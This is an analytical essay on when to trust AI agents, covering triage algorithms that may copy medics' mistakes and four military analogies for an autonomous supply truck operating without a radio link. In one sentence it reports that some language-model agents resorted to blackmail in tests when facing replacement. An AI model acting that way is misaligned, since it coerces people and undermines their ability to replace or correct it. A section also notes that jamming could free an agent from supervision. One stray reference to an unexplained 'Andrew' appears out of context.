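Shared values alone don't justify trusting an agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person also weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are and which actions it can take. Trusting an agent with every problem would require near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs.

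Triage decisions depend on both values and judgments of fact. A medic who passes over a man with a chest wound may give less weight to his claim to treatment, or she may underestimate his chances of survival. An algorithm fitted to her choices could learn that mistake as if it were one of her values. Showing everyone the same severity score, as Cohn and colleagues did, makes it easier to isolate values but leaves little opportunity to see whether an algorithm has copied a medic's errors.

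Suppose a medic must judge which of two casualties will die first without surgery, and she is right 80% of the time. A machine that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, will agree with her in 74% of cases. A second machine copies her answer 95% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, and is right in 77% of cases. If she trusts the machine that agrees with her more often, she will choose the less accurate one.

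Clinicians do seem to trust an AI when it agrees with them. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, one participant saw no reason to distrust the model because "everything fits with my own clinical judgment". In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

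An experiment could separate the two explanations by using records of real casualties whose outcomes are known. Researchers would build four algorithms, one for each combination of values (similar to the medic's or different) and survival estimates (accurate or inaccurate). Some of the inaccurate estimates would repeat the medic's earlier mistakes. If medics preferred similar values but turned away from algorithms that repeated their mistakes, their trust would be reasonably calibrated. If they delegated just as readily to those algorithms, similarity would be keeping them from noticing errors. Cohn, Smith, McVay and their colleagues measured trust or delegation, but not how many patients would have lived.

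A medic may also not want a machine to copy how she decides. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI that mirrors human reasoning, asks people about the process they would want to use with "sufficient time and information". This can differ from the process they use under pressure. A medic who learns that she favours her own unit might ask the developers to correct this bias before the machine repeats it hundreds of times.

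### Whose values should count

The case for copying a medic's preferences is weakest when they override medical need. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The baseline model treats the thief first. When the developers set it to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit". The software worked as configured, but a medic who made that choice would be punishing a patient.

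The same applies to favouring one's own side. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an army can't lawfully field a machine that treats a comrade before a more badly wounded enemy, even if the medic it imitates would do the same. Measuring such preferences is still useful because an army could use the results to train medics out of them.

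An institution can write its rules down, apply them to every casualty and answer for them in public. Bray's work shows that the approach can align a model with written triage protocols instead of a person. But when a protocol leaves two patients tied, somebody has to choose between them, and there is a better case for using a medic's judgment about, say, continuing care.

Patients, who have the most at stake, have the least say. They can't choose which medic's profile the machine uses, and under the programme's method two people with identical injuries could get different treatment because different medics had answered the probes. Patients' own priorities should count most in decisions about their own care, such as whether to risk an operation that might leave them disabled. McVay and colleagues list a tool that reflects those priorities as a possible use of their method. Such a tool can't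 decide who is treated first, though, because nearly every patient would choose themselves.

Relatives may also want someone to answer for a death. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that many people want to know that whoever was responsible feels regret or did their best. A medic whose priorities the machine copied may never have seen the patient, so the commander who decided to use the machine and the institution that set its limits would have to explain why it left the patient until last.

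## Teammate, subordinate, working dog or tool

A commander who answers for a triage machine's decisions is in much the same position as one who answers for a junior officer's, but writers on military AI disagree about whether the machine itself is like a junior officer. Some compare it to a teammate or a working animal, and others insist it is a tool. The choice of comparison affects what evidence an operator looks for and how much of the research on trust between people applies.

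Suppose a supply officer is about to send an uncrewed truck, driven by an AI agent, to a forward post. Jamming will probably cut the radio link for two hours, and the bridge on the planned route may be blocked. She must decide now whether the agent may find another road by itself or must stop and wait.

Nobody can check the agent's decisions while the link is down, so *d* in the checking rule is zero. The officer can only compare the expected loss from a bad detour with the harm from waiting. If losing the truck would be 20 times as bad as the delay, she should allow a detour when the chance of losing it that way is below 5%. By the 3/*n* bound, she would need about 60 detours in similar conditions without a failure to be reasonably sure of that. She probably has far fewer, so she needs other evidence.

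Always making the machine wait has a downside too. Balis and O'Neill (2022) report in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, that NASA underused its early Mars rovers' ability to act alone because it feared a failure, and had large teams of engineers manage them closely instead.

### A teammate

Treating the agent as a teammate makes the most sense when it and the people around it depend on each other. The post needs the truck's cargo, and the truck needs the sentries to recognise it. If the truck arrives from the east when they expect it from the west, they may shoot at it. If it stops, the post may send out a patrol to look for it.

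An officer who takes this view would ask whether the agent and the soldiers at the post have practised losing contact, and whether each can predict what the other will do. In a similar example from Konaev and colleagues, a soldier driving in a partly uncrewed convoy needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, describe teams in which people and AI learn from each other and build a shared picture of the mission. They also simulate how much authority such a team gives its AI. With the weights they chose, the rule is:

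change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Their example starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18. Cutting communications would stop the updates that maintain shared awareness. But even if shared awareness fell to zero, authority would still rise at a rate of 0.09, because trust makes up for the loss. That seems wrong for the truck, which shouldn't gain authority after losing contact with its team just because people trusted it beforehand. In the full simulation, trust later collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. Maathuis and Cools assumed the starting values, so the simulation illustrates a design but is weak evidence of how real teams behave.

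One objection to the teammate view is that a truck has no stake in the mission. Its defenders can reply that coordination doesn't require a stake, only that each side can predict the other. That answers the concern of the sentries, who need to know which road the truck will take, but it doesn't help the officer judge whether the agent will choose a sensible road. Understanding a machine may not improve results much either. Maathuis and Cools cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which learning together helped people understand a robot but didn't necessarily make the team perform better.

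### A subordinate

Armies already have a method for letting people act when they can't reach their commander. Under the doctrine in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why (the "commander's intent") but lets them choose how. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman's reply six days later showed that he understood what Grant wanted.

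Under the Army manual, a subordinate whose orders no longer fit the situation should try to contact the commander. If he can't, he must depart from the orders while staying within the commander's intent. If he is unsure whether to ask or to seize a passing opportunity, he should act. The manual's example is the 1943 invasion of Sicily, when high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. They attacked in small groups wherever they landed, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. Because the Army chose a success, the example doesn't show how often such initiative ends badly.

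An officer who thinks of the agent as a subordinate would do roughly what Grant did. She would state the purpose and the limits, then have the agent explain what it would do if the bridge were blocked. She would already have let it choose routes in training, where mistakes do little harm. Under the manual, commanders should consider risk and legal or ethical ambiguity when they decide how much control to keep, so she might allow a detour across open country but not through a village.

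The manual's account of trust is hard to apply to an AI agent because it rests on personal qualities such as competence, character and commitment, which soldiers must see in action. But under the same manual, soldiers should also extend a basic level of trust to strangers who share their training and doctrine. An agent that had passed suitable tests might earn that basic trust.

But a lieutenant also knows many things that nobody has told him. Given a mission order such as "Get the supplies there by six," he would understand that he shouldn't drive through a crowded refugee camp to save ten minutes. Andrew's request to move up the gym's waiting list was, in effect, also a mission order.

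Even people apply the doctrine unevenly. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* quotes General Townsend, the head of the Army's training command, as saying many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere" because practice didn't match it.

In the manual, subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This practice would be dangerous in a machine. If the radio link were down, an agent following this rule would go ahead because no refusal could reach it. An enemy could then free the agent from supervision by jamming the radio.

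### A working dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI systems to military dogs. Handlers can train a dog to be highly reliable without being able to inspect its reasons, but the dog may still act against their wishes. Wood prefers this comparison to the popular image of a centaur, half human and half machine, because that image hides the machine's ability to act independently.

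He therefore wants armies to replace "users" with "handlers", who would work with a system from training through to repair. They would try to trick or break it, and would have a say in how engineers retrain it after a mistake. He points out that training affects how an animal does a task as well as whether it can. A hunting retriever told to fetch something runs straight for it, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe.

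The supply officer would ask who the truck's handler is. She would also ask whether that person had watched it handle blocked bridges in training, had tried to make it choose a bad road, and would let it drive unsupervised today. She would want to know whether its training had rewarded speed more than caution.

Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. He notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. In a footnote, he concedes that owners can sense when something is wrong but aren't always as good as the psychologist at predicting what their animals will do. Trusting an animal more while predicting its behavior less well looks like overtrust, so the comparison supports his argument less than he suggests.

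Wood can answer that a handler isn't an ordinary pet owner, because she deliberately provokes failures and has some technical knowledge. This is a strong reply, since someone who has made a truck go wrong 30 times has seen much that the owner of a well-behaved dog hasn't. But he offers an argument rather than an experiment, so he hasn't shown that handlers predict an AI system's failures better than other people do.

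### A tool

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI isn't the kind of thing people can trust. On this account, people who trust someone are confident that the person will do something, believe the person is competent, are vulnerable to what the person does, may feel betrayed if the person fails them, and believe the person acts from goodwill or from a commitment to do what they ought. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. People can still rely on AI, by which Ryan means confidently predicting what it will do without considering its motives.

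His concern is partly practical. He thinks that if people call a machine trustworthy, they pay less attention to the responsibility of those who built it and chose to use it.

Balis and O'Neill still use the word "trust", but they define it as having positive expectations of an AI's behaviour, whatever its intentions. They divide this trust among the purpose people use the AI for, its data, its process, its outputs and the organisation around it. They multiply the five parts, so if trust in one is zero, the total is zero. If an enemy has given the truck a false map, for example, confidence in its driving can't make up for that. Multiplying makes their account more cautious than Maathuis and Cools's simulation, which uses a sum. Balis and O'Neill also speak of artificial teammates, so they don't fully hold the tool view. Their paper builds on a report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company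 with an interest in armies adopting such systems.

People can also trust a tool through the person responsible for it, which Balis and O'Neill call transitive trust. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The Army helped restore their confidence by insisting that the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute it had packed, chosen at random so that he couldn't prepare a good one for himself. His willingness to jump showed that he believed the machine was safe, though he could still have been wrong about rare faults.

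An officer who sees the agent as a tool would ask how it performed in tests where a bridge was blocked and it had no radio link. She would also ask who had approved it for this use, and what that person or the maker would lose if it failed.

Wood thinks treating an unpredictable system like a hammer is risky and perhaps negligent. Defenders of the tool view can reply that people already rely on complicated machines they don't understand, provided someone competent has tested them. But this reply depends on testing, and Balis and O'Neill admit that nobody has a satisfactory way to test systems that learn.

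### Goals of its own

A subordinate can have private ambitions, and a dog has appetites that training doesn't remove. If the agent is only a tool, the goals that matter belong to the people who built it, bought it or are trying to sabotage it.

Ryan, like Balis and O'Neill, was writing about narrow AI, which performs limited tasks, and in 2020 Ryan regarded anything more general as speculative. Agents built on language models now do a much wider range of work, and some models resorted to blackmail in tests when they faced replacement. Ryan denies that AI has emotions or responsibility, not that it can do harm, so this doesn't refute Ryan's argument, but it does make an agent's apparent aims harder to ignore.

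The tool view's best answer is that the officer needs to predict what the agent will do, which she can do without knowing its motive. If the agent took a safe road in 58 of 60 tests, she can use that figure whether or not it "wanted" to arrive. This approach works well for situations like the ones tested.

Knowing the agent's goal could help her predict more of what it would do in new situations. If she knew that it would put punctuality above everything else, she could foresee that it would drive through the village even if nobody had tested that. But she would have to be right about the goal, and the goal would have to be stable, whereas the behaviour in the blackmail tests didn't seem stable. A guess about what an agent wants can therefore help her choose the next test, but she should still run it.

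### Who answers for a bad detour

According to the U.S. Army's manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use that authority. A lieutenant knows before he picks a road that losing a truck through carelessness may damage his career. Engineers may prevent a repeat by retraining an agent after it fails, but a commander can't count on the prospect of retraining to make the agent careful beforehand.

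This is a good reason not to copy the doctrine's preference for action. The manual quotes a 1941 regulation warning soldiers that they would be censured more severely for inaction than for an error of judgement. That may be useful advice for people who hesitate for fear of blame, because they also know they will be held responsible for recklessness. But an agent that can't tell whether a detour fits the officer's intent should stop by default, unless stopping is clearly more dangerous, as it would be under fire.

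Wood makes the handler responsible for what the system does. An army could abuse this arrangement by blaming handlers for faults they couldn't have foreseen. Hawley thought an Army board had judged the Patriot tactical director with hindsight in much the same way. Wood replies that handlers would take part in the training and could refuse to release the system.

That seems fair to a handler who has those powers. But the truck's handler can't call it back once the link is down, so she needs the right to refuse to send it out. Someone who installs a commercial agent at home had no part in its training and can't order the maker to retrain it, so he would have a handler's duties without the power to carry them out. The tool view divides responsibility more sensibly here, because the maker also has to answer for what it sold.

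### Updates and copies

An agent may make quite different decisions after a software update, whereas a lieutenant who comes back from a training course is still the same person. This is a particular problem for Wood's handlers, who rely on familiarity. Wood also worries that handlers will grow too attached to their machines, and mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests pairing each handler with the software, so that the army can treat the vehicle as replaceable. But the handler would then rely on familiarity with the software, which is the part of the machine most likely to change.

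Balis and O'Neill propose "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the rules that keep aircraft fit to fly. They don't spell out a procedure, but the truck's engineers could rerun every earlier detour in a simulator after each update and look for changed decisions. This could be quick, since ARTUµ, an AI that controlled the sensors and navigation of a US spy plane in 2020, went through more than a million training simulations in just over a month.

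Until the tests are finished, the officer has to rely on the maker's reputation. After an update, much of what she learned from working with the agent no longer applies, but what she knows about its maker still does. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) makes a similar distinction between trust within a unit, which leaders and teams gain or lose daily, and soldiers' trust in the Army as an institution. But a maker's record is usually short. If it has released 12 updates without a serious fault, the chance of one in the next update could still be as high as 22%.

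Wood acknowledges that networked machines differ from dogs because one fault can spread to many of them. Suppose an army sends out 20 trucks, each with a 5% chance of making a disastrous detour. On average, it will lose one. If the trucks fail independently, the chance of losing more than three is under 2%. If they all share one fault and meet the same conditions, the chance of losing all 20 is 5%. An army that can absorb the loss of three trucks but not of 20 should test shared software much more strictly, or avoid running the same version on every truck.

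One copy's record is also evidence about the others. If 20 identical trucks have each completed three detours, the officer has up to 60 detours of evidence about their common software, though that evidence is weaker if the trucks all used the same road on the same day. If 20 lieutenants had each completed three detours, she would have very little evidence about any one of them.

### Which findings about people still apply

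How much of the research on leaders and teams the officer can use depends on which comparison she accepts.

| View of the agent | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate | Joint practice, shared plans, warnings about limits | Treating agreement between copies as independent confirmation |
| Subordinate | Clear intent, more freedom after good performance in training | Judging character from sacrifice or fear of punishment |
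| Working dog | Long experience of one partner, if its behaviour stays the same | Sincerity, and loyalty that survives retraining |
| Tool | Soldiers' grounds for trusting leaders, applied to makers and commanders | Goodwill inferred from the machine's own apologies or promises |

Sweeney's soldiers judged leaders by competence, character and caring. If the officer treated the agent as a subordinate, she would look for all three in it and find good evidence only of competence. If she treated it as a tool, she would look for competence in the agent and for character and caring in the people behind it. That is more practical, because people can keep or break promises, admit faults and pay for damage.

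The tool view therefore seems the best guide to whom she should trust, but it is less useful for deciding what to tell the truck before it leaves. She can still give it orders as she would a subordinate, have a handler try to mislead it, and tell the sentries which roads it might use, without having to believe that the truck is loyal.
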